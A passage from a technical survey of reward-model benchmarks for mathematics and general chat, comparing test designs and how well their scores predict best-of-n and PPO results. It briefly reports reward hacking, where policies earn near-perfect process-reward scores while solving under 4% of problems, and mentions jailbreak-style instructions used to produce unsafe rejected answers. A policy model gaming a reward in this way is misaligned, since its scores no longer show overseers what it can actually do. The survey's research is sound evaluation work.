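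Even the best model in the original comparison, InternLM2-7B-Reward, got only 37.3%.

Process reward models need a rule for combining step scores into one number, and the rule itself can create a shortcut. Multiplying the scores penalizes every extra step. If each step scores 0.95, a three-step solution gets 0.86 and an eight-step solution gets 0.66. The geometric mean, which takes the nth root of the product of n step scores, gives both 0.95. RewardBench's correct solutions have fewer steps than the incorrect ones, so the product helps there. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, a process reward model, scores 94.4 on RewardBench's pairs with the product but 81.4 with the geometric mean. On RewardMATH, its score falls only from 17.2 to 15.7 with the same change, and the three other process reward models that Du and colleagues list gain about two points each.

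The geometric mean is one of several reasonable ways to combine step scores. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of success at each step, and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained to locate the first error. Kim and colleagues use the geometric mean for both, so their results reflect both the reward model and the rule for combining its scores.

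Most generative judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero on RewardMATH because they gave right and wrong solutions the same grade. GPT-4o scored 26.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.3%. The scores are low partly because RewardMATH counts ties as errors, as *Time to REFLECT* does. A judge that gave random grades from 1 to 5 would score 2.9%. One that gave all ten solutions the same grade would score zero, although it would select the correct solution 10% of the time if ties were broken at random.

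### Whether RewardMATH predicts optimization

The 2024 paper tested how well each benchmark's scores correlate with the accuracy of optimized policies on mathematics tests. The correlation was strong and positive for RewardMATH and weak for RewardBench. The later paper reports figures for 14 reward models. With MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the mathematics policy, accuracy on MATH500 after best-of-64 had an r² of 0.94 with RewardMATH scores and 0.03 with scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

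With OASST-Pythia-1.4B, one of RewardBench's top models, gold reward collapsed quickly as best-of-n moved the policy further. It generally collapsed less with reward models that scored higher on RewardMATH. A separate experiment, similar to one by Gao and colleagues, used proxy reward models trained on different amounts of data. Proxies trained on less data reached their peak at a lower KL divergence, and the oracle reward, which checks the final result, also showed overoptimization.

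All of this comes from the team that built the benchmark. Two other groups have published figures that allow an outside check. Liu, Chen and colleagues report RewardMATH scores next to best-of-8 results for solutions from eight language models:

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH | Best-of-8, MATH500 | Best-of-8, seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 | 74.2 | 62.3 |
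| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1 | 34.0 | 76.5 | 61.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 37.3 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 78.5 | 51.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6 | 57.8 | 85.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 | 86.6 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 69.5 |

RewardMATH ranks the seven models in the same order as their average over seven test sets, except that the first two are swapped. (The Skywork-Reward model in the best-of-8 test may be a slightly newer version.) Its score differences are harder to interpret, since Skywork-o1-Open-PRM is 17 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B on RewardMATH but selects answers equally well on MATH500.

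RewardBench scores would have misled a developer here. Choosing the most common result among the eight solutions, without a reward model, gets 83.1% on MATH500. The first three models in the table do worse than this when they select a solution, even though they score about 95 or more on RewardBench's pairs.

Du and colleagues tested four ways of getting a score from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without training it as a reward model, and used each to choose among 16 of its own solutions:

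| Method | RewardMATH | Best-of-16, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how predictable the whole text is) | 2.1 | 55.8 |
| Grade on a five-point scale | 13.3 | 64.0 |
| Probability of answering "yes" when asked if the solution is right | 16.6 | 67.4 |
| Confidence (average probability of the final result's tokens) | 27.1 | 72.2 |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns. Perplexity scores far below chance on RewardMATH, and it also selects answers poorly, since the model gets 71.2% when it answers each problem once. Four methods is a small sample, but they differ from the reward models that the benchmark's builders used.

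The success of the confidence method also exposes a limit of RewardMATH. All of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones end in the right result, so a reward model can do well by recognizing that result, whether or not it checks the steps. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a reward model would detect faulty reasoning that leads to the right result. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, confidence in the result scores 40.2%, more than any reward model in the original comparison. Across eight language models, the correlation between performance on mathematics problems and RewardMATH scores with this method was 0.83.

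*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* turned RewardMATH back into pairs by matching each correct solution with one of its nine wrong solutions, chosen at random. Validation tools improved judges' performance more on these pairs than on RewardBench's, as would be expected if judging the RewardMATH pairs depends less on style and more on mathematics.

### Sixteen designs

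RewardMATH differs from RewardBench in who wrote the correct solutions, who wrote the wrong ones, how many there are, and how the score combines them, so its success doesn't show which of these changes helped. For the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues built 16 test sets, labeled A to P, from the MATH500 problems. They scored the same 14 reward models on each and calculated the r² between those scores and γ. A good design should give low scores to reward models with a high γ.

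Evaluating a reward model on RewardMATH takes 4,830 scores, about a hundredth of the 512,000 needed to measure γ for one policy.

Designs A to H have one correct and one wrong solution per problem, so they isolate the effect of who wrote them. These are the r² values with the oracle version of γ for the mathematics policy, using the published scores to fill in D and E:

| Correct solution | Wrong: base GPT-4 | Wrong: Gemma-2-27B | Wrong: Qwen1.5-7B | Wrong: mixed pool |
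|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A: 0.032 | B: 0.117 | C: 0.285 | D: 0.253 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | E: 0.179 | F: 0.497 | G: 0.683 | H: 0.820 |

Design A is RewardBench's mathematics subset. Rewriting its correct solutions raises r² by 0.15, and replacing its wrong solutions with ones from the mixed pool raises it by 0.22. Making both changes raises it by 0.79, far more than the sum of the separate gains, because either change alone leaves a difference in how the correct and wrong solutions are written. When only the wrong solutions are replaced, the correct ones still look human and stand out from the varied machine-written errors. Rewriting only the correct solutions leaves all the wrong ones coming from base GPT-4, so a reward model can recognize them by their style.

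The source of the wrong solutions also matters more after the correct solutions are rewritten. Kim and colleagues also tested Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite as sources. When the correct solutions are human-written, taking all the wrong ones from any one of the four models other than base GPT-4 gives r² values from 0.117 to 0.329. These average 0.245, about the same as the mixed pool's 0.253. With rewritten solutions, the same four models give 0.497 to 0.752, and the mixed pool gives a higher value than any of them.

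Mixing sources probably helps because a reward model's bias toward one source's style affects every pair when that source wrote all the wrong solutions. With many sources, the bias raises the score on some problems and lowers it on others. A builder who must use a single source also can't know beforehand whether it will work as well as Mixtral, which had an r² of 0.752 in this experiment, or as poorly as Gemma, which had 0.497.

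### Three styles or three models

The other eight designs use several answers per problem. "Strict" and "average" refer to strict accuracy and average pairwise accuracy:

| Design | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Measure | r² with oracle γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 by GPT-4o | 1 by GPT-4o in 3 styles | Strict | 0.214 |
| J | 1 by GPT-4o | 3 from the pool | Strict | 0.915 |
| K | 1 by GPT-4o in 3 styles | 1 by GPT-4o in 3 styles | Average | 0.408 |
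| L | 1 by GPT-4o in 3 styles | 3 from the pool | Average | 0.678 |
| M | 1 by GPT-4o | 9 from the pool | Strict | 0.936 |
| N | 1 by GPT-4o | 9 from the pool | See below | 0.933 |
| O | 3 from the pool | 3 from the pool | Strict | 0.943 |
| P | 3 from the pool | 3 from the pool | Average | 0.892 |

Design M is RewardMATH, and K follows RM-Bench's method of restyling one correct and one wrong solution.

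The number of comparisons matters less than which solutions are compared. Designs I and J both compare one correct solution with three wrong ones, but r² is 0.214 for I and 0.915 for J. Design I does worse even than H, which has only one wrong solution. Designs K, L and P all make nine comparisons per problem. Replacing the restyled wrong solutions with different ones raises r² from 0.408 to 0.678, and doing the same for the correct solutions raises it to 0.892.

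Restyling a wrong solution tests whether a reward model's score for one error changes with its presentation, but a policy can make many other errors. In the problem about 240k, whose answer is 900, all three wrong solutions in the restyled set make the same mistake with the power of 2 and get 450. The three wrong solutions from the pool make different mistakes. GPT-3.5 gets 120 because it divides where it should multiply, Gemma-2-27B gets 225 because it leaves out the missing factors of 2, and WizardMath gets 3 after starting from a confused condition on the exponents.

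Kim and colleagues also measured this variety directly. They used an embedding model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They defined diversity as one minus the cosine similarity of these lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Averaged over all problems, diversity was low for the restyled solutions and considerably higher for solutions from different models. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because solutions from different models also differ in author and in type of error, and an embedding may change more when the wording changes than when an exponent is wrong.

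Restyling creates large differences in length, so Kim and colleagues checked whether these differences caused K's poor result. They kept only the three comparisons in which the correct and the wrong solution had the same style. That lowered r² further, from 0.408 to 0.340.

This is still not a fair test of RM-Bench itself. RM-Bench's correct and wrong solutions have nearly equal lengths within each style. The reproduction's correct solutions vary in length from style to style as intended, but its wrong ones vary much less. Asking for a concise wrong solution to an easy problem usually produced a correct one, and the deliberately wrong solutions tended to be wordy. RM-Bench was also designed to show, through its easy and hard comparisons, how much style affects a reward model, and averaging all nine comparisons hides this.

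### How certain the differences are

Kim and colleagues repeated three designs with another random seed to check whether the results depended on which solutions were drawn. Drawing new solutions made little difference, with r² changing from 0.820 to 0.819 for H, from 0.915 to 0.914 for J, and from 0.678 to 0.704 for L.

The choice of reward models adds more uncertainty, because there are only 14 and the check used the same ones. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for r² of 0.52 to 0.94 for H and 0.03 to 0.76 for K. The difference between RewardBench's pairs and the best designs is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of designs with an r² above about 0.8 is much less certain.

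Two of the 14, the process reward models Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, have by far the lowest γ and could produce a high r² almost by themselves. Recalculating r² without them gives 0.66 for H, 0.88 for M, 0.89 for O and 0.91 for P. So designs with several different answers keep their strong relationship with γ, while the best design with single pairs loses much of it. This is better evidence for the second design principle than the full results, in which the r² for H is not much lower.

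Most of the benefit comes from the first few wrong solutions. With strict accuracy, using three wrong solutions instead of one raises r² from 0.820 to 0.915, while using nine raises it only to 0.936.

Kim and colleagues conclude that strict accuracy tracks γ better than average pairwise accuracy does. They base this on comparing M with N and O with P, but N's scores cannot be average pairwise accuracies. Both H and N compare GPT-4o's solution with random wrong solutions from the same pool, so their averages should be nearly equal. Yet OASST-Pythia-1.4B scores 50.6 in H and 27.0 in N, and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM scores 86.1 and 70.6. N's scores look like mean reciprocal ranks, where guessing among ten answers would give 29. If so, the comparison shows that mean reciprocal rank tracks γ about as well as strict accuracy does (0.933 against 0.936).

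O and P use the same six solutions per problem and differ only in the measure. The r² is 0.943 for strict accuracy and 0.892 for the average, but without the two process reward models it is 0.89 for strict accuracy and 0.91 for the average. It is unclear from these data which measure tracks γ better.

### Goodhart's law and PPO

Kim and colleagues also tested how well each design predicted the results of PPO. Designs with a higher r² with γ usually predicted PPO better, until r² passed about 0.9. Above that, the designs closest to γ predicted PPO less well. Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law and advise builders to use γ as a check on a benchmark rather than as the goal. They suggest that PPO needs a steady learning signal more than the strict ranking that suits best-of-n.

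The published scores allow a closer look. This table gives the r² between a design's scores and three outcomes for the mathematics policy. Gaokao-math is the set of exam problems on which Kim and colleagues tested best-of-64, and the PPO column covers the ten reward models that they used for training:

| Design | Oracle γ | Best-of-64, Gaokao-math | PPO, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
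| I | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| K (restyled solutions) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| L | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| H (single pairs) | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| P (3 and 3, average) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| J | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| M (RewardMATH) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| O (3 and 3, strict) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Reading down the PPO column, the values rise steeply until design L and then hardly change. Without design P, they would appear to level off between 0.67 and 0.75, so the apparent peak and decline depend mostly on that one design.

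The cleanest comparison is again between O and P, with an r² of 0.74 and 0.83. A Fisher transformation shows whether ten reward models are enough to tell these apart. It converts a correlation r into a quantity whose errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

The correlations, 0.862 and 0.911, are the square roots of the r² values. Fisher's transformation converts them to z = 1.30 and z = 1.54, a difference of 0.24. If the two correlations came from separate groups of ten reward models, the standard error of the difference would be √(2/7) = 0.53, more than twice the difference itself.

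However, both use the same reward models, PPO results and solutions, so much of the random error is common to both and cancels out. The scores on O and P have a correlation of 0.95 across the ten models. A test that allows for this correlation lowers the standard error to about 0.24, so the difference is one standard error. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

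For the second policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the r² with PPO is 0.78 for O and 0.82 for P. The difference is in the same direction as for the first policy, but this is weak confirmation because only nine reward models were used, and seven of them were also among the ten used with the first policy.

There is also a simpler explanation than a conflict between ranking and learning signals. O and P rank the 14 reward models almost identically, with only three swaps between neighbors. Their rank correlation with PPO accuracy is 0.92 in both cases. What differs is the spacing:

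| Reward model | O (strict) | P (average) | Best-of-64, MATH500 | PPO, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 39.4 | 79.7 | 56.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 34.1 | 78.5 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 31.3 | 76.4 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 19.5 | 70.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 |
| OASST-Pythia-1.4B | 8.1 | 56.8 | 26.2 | 26.0 |

Strict accuracy doubles from Eurus-RM-7B to Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and best-of-64 accuracy rises by 21 points, but PPO accuracy rises by only 0.2. The stronger models also score close together on average pairwise accuracy, though less so than on PPO accuracy. The relationship with PPO accuracy is therefore closer to linear for P than for O, even though a developer who chose a reward model by its rank would do equally well with either.

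The results in the PPO column may be close together because training changed the policy too little for differences between decent reward models to matter. Kim and colleagues trained for two epochs on 30,000 problems, with a very low learning rate and a KL penalty. Longer training could spread the results out or change their order. *Reward Under Attack* reports that policies trained on the scores of leading process reward models can earn nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right. It tested Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which lead on designs H, J, L, M, O and P.

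Kim and colleagues' advice is sensible even though the decline may be due to chance. They measured γ with best-of-n, so tuning a benchmark to match γ tunes it to best-of-n. They also note that a design that matched γ perfectly could be valid only for one optimization method and one group of settings.

### The same problems on both sides

All 16 designs, the measurement of γ and the PPO test use problems from MATH500. A reward model that has seen solutions to these problems in its training data, or happens to be good at the kinds of problem in this set, will score well on the benchmark and also select well when γ is measured. The two numbers will then agree more than they would on fresh problems. The policy's own solutions are not in the test sets, but that removes only part of the overlap.

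The Gaokao-math column gives a rough idea of how much the overlap matters, because those problems were not used for the benchmark or for γ. RewardMATH's r² with best-of-64 accuracy falls from 0.94 on MATH500 to 0.83 on Gaokao-math, and P's falls from 0.87 to 0.75. O's barely changes, from 0.94 to 0.93, and that of RewardBench's pairs stays near zero on both. The overlap therefore seems to raise r² by about 0.1 for some designs, but it does not cause the gap between RewardBench and the designs with varied solutions.

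No such check exists for PPO, which Kim and colleagues tested only on MATH500. The Gaokao results use the same policy and the same 14 reward models, so they show that the findings carry over to new problems, but not whether they carry over to new reward models. The best-of-8 results from Liu, Chen and colleagues give a little evidence that they do, since three of their seven reward models are not among the 14 and RewardMATH ranks those three in the same order as their average results.

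## Tests with several answers outside mathematics

In mathematics it is easy to give each problem nine wrong solutions, because a program can compare every final result with the known one. A cover letter or a piece of travel advice has no final result to compare, so each rejected answer has to be judged worse than the chosen one. With nine rejected answers, all nine judgments have to be right. Builders of general benchmarks have used language models, programs, people, or a mixture of the three to make these judgments.

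### Grades from a language model

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains about 3,200 prompts from real users, mostly selected from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The prompts are sorted into 49 scenarios, such as translation, role play and requests about violent crime. Fourteen language models of very different strength supplied the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features that a good answer to it should have, then graded every answer from 1 to 5 according to how many of those features it had.

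Two answers with different grades form a pair if the grades are less than 2.5 points apart. An answer that outscores at least two others becomes the winner of a list, and those others are the losers. A winner doesn't have to be the best answer to its prompt, so one prompt can supply several lists. The measure for the 3,786 lists is strict accuracy.

Scores on the lists averaged about 17.5 points lower than on the pairs. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a random scorer gets 50% on pairs and at most 33% on lists. The more useful result is that models with similar scores on pairs can have very different scores on lists. These are five models' results, in percent, on the prompts that test harmlessness:

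| Model | Pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 67.1 | 49.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 67.0 | 49.9 |
| ArmoRM | 66.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.3 | 26.7 |

The models are within two points of one another on pairs but up to 23 points apart on lists, much like the hypothetical models A and B. The last two are general-purpose judges, and Zhou and colleagues note that judges sometimes give neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety rules. Two other judges in their results have identical scores on pairs and lists in this category, to the third decimal, which looks like a copying error.

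They also conclude that a reward model can hardly be good at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two rankings of their top ten models have a correlation of −0.57. But choosing the top ten by the average of the two scores tends to produce a negative correlation even if there is no trade-off, since a model that is weak on one score gets in only by being strong on the other. Across all 19 models in their table, the correlation between the two scores is about +0.77.

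To test the benchmark, the researchers had reward models choose among five answers to prompts from other test sets. Rankings based on lists generally matched the quality of the selected answers better than rankings based on pairs did. The researchers did not try PPO.

### Answers that a program can check

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), built partly from five existing test sets with checkable answers. These cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, Python programming, and instructions that a program can verify. Four language models each gave 32 answers to every prompt. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right. When a model rarely answers a multiple-choice question correctly, its right answers may be lucky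 guesses with nonsensical reasoning. The final set has 2,555 prompts.

Frick and colleagues use 32 answers to each prompt, all from the same model, as in best-of-n. For every K from 1 to 32, they draw K answers at random, have the reward model pick one, and record how often the pick is right. They don't require every right answer to outscore every wrong one. They summarize the resulting curve by its highest point, its value at 32, and an average squared error. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the squared error is the probability that the sample contained a right answer and the reward model picked a wrong one.

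If the curve's highest point is well above its value at 32, the reward model has started to select worse answers as the number of answers to choose from grows. Strict accuracy on a fixed list can't show this. The curves of many reward models did decline on the programming problems.

Length may be part of the reason. To compare reward models with judges, the researchers also drew pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name favors longer answers, ranked only 31% of the programming pairs correctly. Reversing its choices would therefore get about 69% right, more than every reward model and judge in their table except one, which got 74%. On the other four test sets, the baseline was close to 50%. So answers from a single model can still differ in length in a way that predicts which are right, though such differences would also occur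 when a reward model is in use.

The curves are better evidence about best-of-n than about long training runs. Frick and colleagues write that 32 answers shift a policy about as far as PPO does, but choosing the best of 32 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, and the policies that Wolf and colleagues trained went past 200 nats.

For open-ended requests, where PPE has no checkable answers, it uses 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. Each of these items therefore has only one comparison.

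### Rankings by people

CheemsBench, a Chinese-language benchmark introduced in *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), relies on human judgment throughout. It has five answers per prompt, partly because of the results of experiments, also led by Wen and Lou, that used each of ten reward models in turn as the gold standard. Of the 2,492 prompts, 1,146 come from public datasets and 1,346 from real users.

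Ranking five long answers at once is hard, so each annotator compares only three. If the answers are A to E, the five tasks are ABC, BCD, CDE, DEA and EAB. Together they cover all ten pairs, and five of the pairs appear twice. Different annotators do the tasks, and their verdicts can conflict:

- ABC: A > B > C
- BCD: D > B > C
- CDE: C > D > E
- DEA: A > D > E
- EAB: A > B > E

The second annotator puts D above C, and the third puts C above D. An algorithm treats each answer as a point and each preference as an arrow, and looks for loops. Here B, C and D form a loop, so the algorithm merges them into one tied group. It repeats this until no loops remain, which gives A > {B, C, D} > E. The ranking keeps seven comparisons (four that A wins and three more that E loses) and drops the three within the tied group.

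The benchmark also averages seven comparisons per prompt, with 17,600 comparisons for 2,492 prompts. About three pairs in ten therefore drop out, because people see no clear difference between the answers or disagree with each other. A benchmark that forced a choice on every pair would include these cases, and many of their labels would be little better than random.

Wen and colleagues report accuracy over all comparisons and *exact match*, the share of prompts on which a reward model gets every comparison right. The best publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scores 75.4% on accuracy and 32.9% on exact match on the prompts from public datasets. If its errors were independent, it would get seven comparisons all right only about 14% of the time. The higher exact match is another sign that errors cluster on certain prompts. A random scorer would order the example above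 correctly 5% of the time.

Preferred answers are on average only 4% shorter than dispreferred ones on the public prompts and 2% shorter on the users' prompts. The builders did not match the lengths, so the similarity seems to be a by-product of comparing answers from capable models.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* combines several kinds of label across 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from users, and the answers come from 20 language models or from people. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected answers, so random guessing gets 25% accuracy.

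| Domain | Prompts | What makes the rejected answers worse | How the builders check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an exact instruction | A program, then people |
| Math | 183 | Wrong results | Majority vote, then people |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should not | Grading rules, then people |
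| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People check the method, not each answer |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | People |

Malik and colleagues obtained factual errors both from mistakes that a model made on its own and from models told to insert subtle errors. One inaccurate answer, about the difference between Test and one-day cricket, invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers to each prompt, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of prompts on which the two models disagreed.

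To test precise instruction following, the researchers added a requirement to a user's prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program can check whether an answer meets the requirement, but not how good the rest of the answer is. If a poor answer meets the requirement and an excellent one misses it, it isn't clear which is better. The researchers therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, so their general quality would be similar, and left out requirements that tend to ruin the text.

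The mathematics prompts come from users and have no official solutions, so the researchers had several models answer each one five times and presumed that the most common result was correct. A smaller model then compared the other answers with that result. Differences in rounding, units and wording made both steps too unreliable, so the researchers checked every item themselves.

The safety labels follow a published classification of requests that a model should refuse or answer only in part. The researchers left out categories that people disagree on, such as requests for opinions. GPT-4o applied the grading rules, and people verified every example. Most recent models refused correctly, so some of the rejected answers had to come from weaker models and from models given instructions designed to override their safety training.

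For the Focus domain, a language model rewrote each user's prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts became the rejected ones. In one example, a user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the rejected answers deal with its effects on international relations, its environmental impact and changes in public opinion.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus. Scores in the small domains are also noisy. Precise instruction following has 160 prompts, so a score of 40% has a standard error of nearly four points, larger than many of the differences between leading models in that domain.

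Unlike RewardMATH, the benchmark gives judges partial credit for ties. A judge that gives its top grade to both the right answer and one wrong answer gets half a point. If three or four answers, including the right one, tie for the top grade, the judge gets a third or a quarter of a point.

Another reason Malik and colleagues used many models was that a benchmark with all its chosen answers from one model would give an unfair advantage to reward models built on that model. They compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models did.

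### Questions with many right answers

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and many wrong ones. A reward model should score any right answer above any wrong one, but there is no reason for it to score red above green. The Ties score combines two tests. The first checks whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The second checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

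Take three invented reward models and four answers, of which only brown is wrong:

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Lowest right minus highest wrong | Highest right minus lowest right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Model 3 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 3.2 |

Model 1 passes both tests, Model 2 passes only the first, and Model 3 fails both. Both gaps come from the same reward model, so its scale does not affect the result.

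Strict accuracy alone would not distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, but they would train very different policies. Suppose the policy initially gives the four answers equally often, and the KL penalty has β = 1. Under Model 1, the ideal policy answers red 46% of the time, green 31%, violet 21% and brown 2%. Under Model 2, it answers red 87% of the time and violet only 1%, barely more often than brown. Training with Model 2 mostly makes the policy stop varying its answers, the effect Malik and colleagues wanted the score to detect.

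### Do altered prompts bring a text gap back?

RewardBench 2 uses changed prompts or special instructions for all the rejected answers in Focus and for more than half of the Factuality items. Frick and colleagues object that forcing errors biases how mistakes look and where they occur, so the resulting pairs don't resemble the answers that a reward model scores during training. If a model told to insert errors also writes slightly differently, a reward model could detect the change in style instead of the error, which would be a text gap.

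Malik and colleagues tested this for Factuality. They built versions of the domain with natural errors only, induced errors only, and both. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models, so induced errors do seem easier to notice. But reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85, so the choice of version changed their ranking only moderately. By contrast, when Kim and colleagues changed who wrote RewardBench's mathematics solutions, some models went from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

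Nobody has published a similar comparison for Focus. Its rejected answers respond to a version of the user's prompt that a language model has rewritten into a different question, so they needn't contain anything unnatural. But users often write carelessly, and the rewritten prompt may be tidier and lead to a different style of answer. Changing the training data from one preference dataset to another raised one 8-billion-parameter reward model's Focus score from 71.3 to 93.7, while its Factuality score fell from 74.3 to 62.9. The second dataset may have trained the model to detect answers that miss the question, or to detect stylistic traces of the rewriting. One way to find out would be to have reward models score the answers without the prompt. The answers alone don't show which one is on topic, so accuracy well above the 25% expected by chance would reveal a text gap.

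A more obvious shortcut in the Safety domain is to score refusals highest. Malik and colleagues combine one answer that declines the request with three that comply. If every item follows this pattern, a reward model could get nearly 100% this way, and the domain would not show whether it also favors needless refusals. The original RewardBench penalized this shortcut by including harmless questions with a refusal as the rejected answer.

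### When the best answer depends on the request

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies the prompt to change which answer is correct, because different readers can need different answers to the same question. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers to one basic request, such as what armed robbery is. The answers differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these five features has five levels, and any two answers must be at least eight levels apart in total. A language model reads all four answers and writes four new prompts, each of which makes a different answer the right choice. In the armed robbery item, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

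This design removes text gaps in a way that matching lengths cannot, because every answer is chosen for one prompt and rejected for the other three. A fixed preference for length, format or author therefore cannot beat guessing. A reward model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four answers in the same order gets exactly one prompt in four right. Of the twelve pairwise comparisons, it gets three right when its first-ranked answer is the chosen one, two when its second is, one when its third is and none when its last is, so its average pairwise accuracy is 6/12 = 50%.

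An 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest average pairwise accuracy among 24 reward models and judges, at 69.97%. It picked the right answer out of four 49.2% of the time, about as often as a 235-billion-parameter judge (49.3%).

Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The reward model ranked all four answers in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the large judge. Consistency is valuable only if the rankings are also accurate, since a model that ranked answers without using the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

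The labels depend heavily on language models, which wrote the answers, the prompts and the paraphrases. Two models reviewed the items, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of them. Because the model that wrote the prompts could see the answers, a prompt may also share wording with its intended answer, which would give reward models another clue to which answer is intended. Zhou and Li point out that they did not test whether high scores lead to better policies. Their benchmark also holds correctness constant in mathematics and code, so it complements tests of correctness rather than replacing them.

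### What a wrong label costs

Under strict accuracy, a single wrong label can fail a whole prompt, just as a single wrong ranking can. Suppose that a share e of the rejected answers are in fact better than the chosen one, and that these errors are independent. A perfect reward model then gets a prompt with k rejected answers right with probability (1 − e)ᵏ:

| Rejected answers per prompt | e = 2% | e = 5% | e = 10% |
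|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 86% | 73% |
| 9 | 83% | 63% | 39% |

Its average pairwise accuracy would be 98%, 95% or 90%, regardless of the number of rejected answers. With nine rejected answers and 5% wrong labels, reward models that would score 90% and 80% with correct labels would get about 57% and 50%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks, so detecting it takes more prompts. A wrong label on the chosen answer is worse, since it corrupts all k comparisons under either measure. PPE's curves are less sensitive to wrong labels, because one wrong label among 32 answers matters only when the reward model picks that answer.

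The real error rates are hard to know. Zhou and colleagues gave 200 of their pairs to three annotators, who agreed with GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. Disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because people also disagree with each other. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the labels more often than the annotators did on helpfulness, at 83.8% of pairs. Random label errors lower every reward model's score, but a reward model that makes the same errors as GPT-4 gets a higher score. A score above about 75% may therefore reflect similarity to GPT-4 more than agreement with human preferences.

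Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by giving less weight to doubtful pairs. Two language models of about 70 billion parameters each voted ten times on every pair, and the size of the majority became the pair's weight. The weighted scores did not predict best-of-n results any better. The researchers suspect that the weighting gives more weight to pairs that large models find easy, which makes the test less demanding.

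Discarding disputed items, as Malik and colleagues did for Factuality, has a similar drawback, because hard cases are more likely to be disputed. Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence for a label than it seems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labeled answer on every Factuality prompt that survived the check, but it scored only 73.3 in that domain when the researchers later tested it as a judge. The instructions were different, and tied grades may explain some of the drop, but a label that depends this much on how a model is asked for it is not very reliable.

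### The extension to code and safety

Kim and colleagues applied their conclusions outside mathematics, using nine reward models that score whole answers. They measured average pairwise accuracy on prompts that each had three chosen and three rejected answers from different language models. For code, they took problems from HumanEvalPack and labeled the answers by running tests. For safety, they combined three sets of harmful and harmless requests and had GPT-4o mini decide whether each answer refused or complied appropriately.

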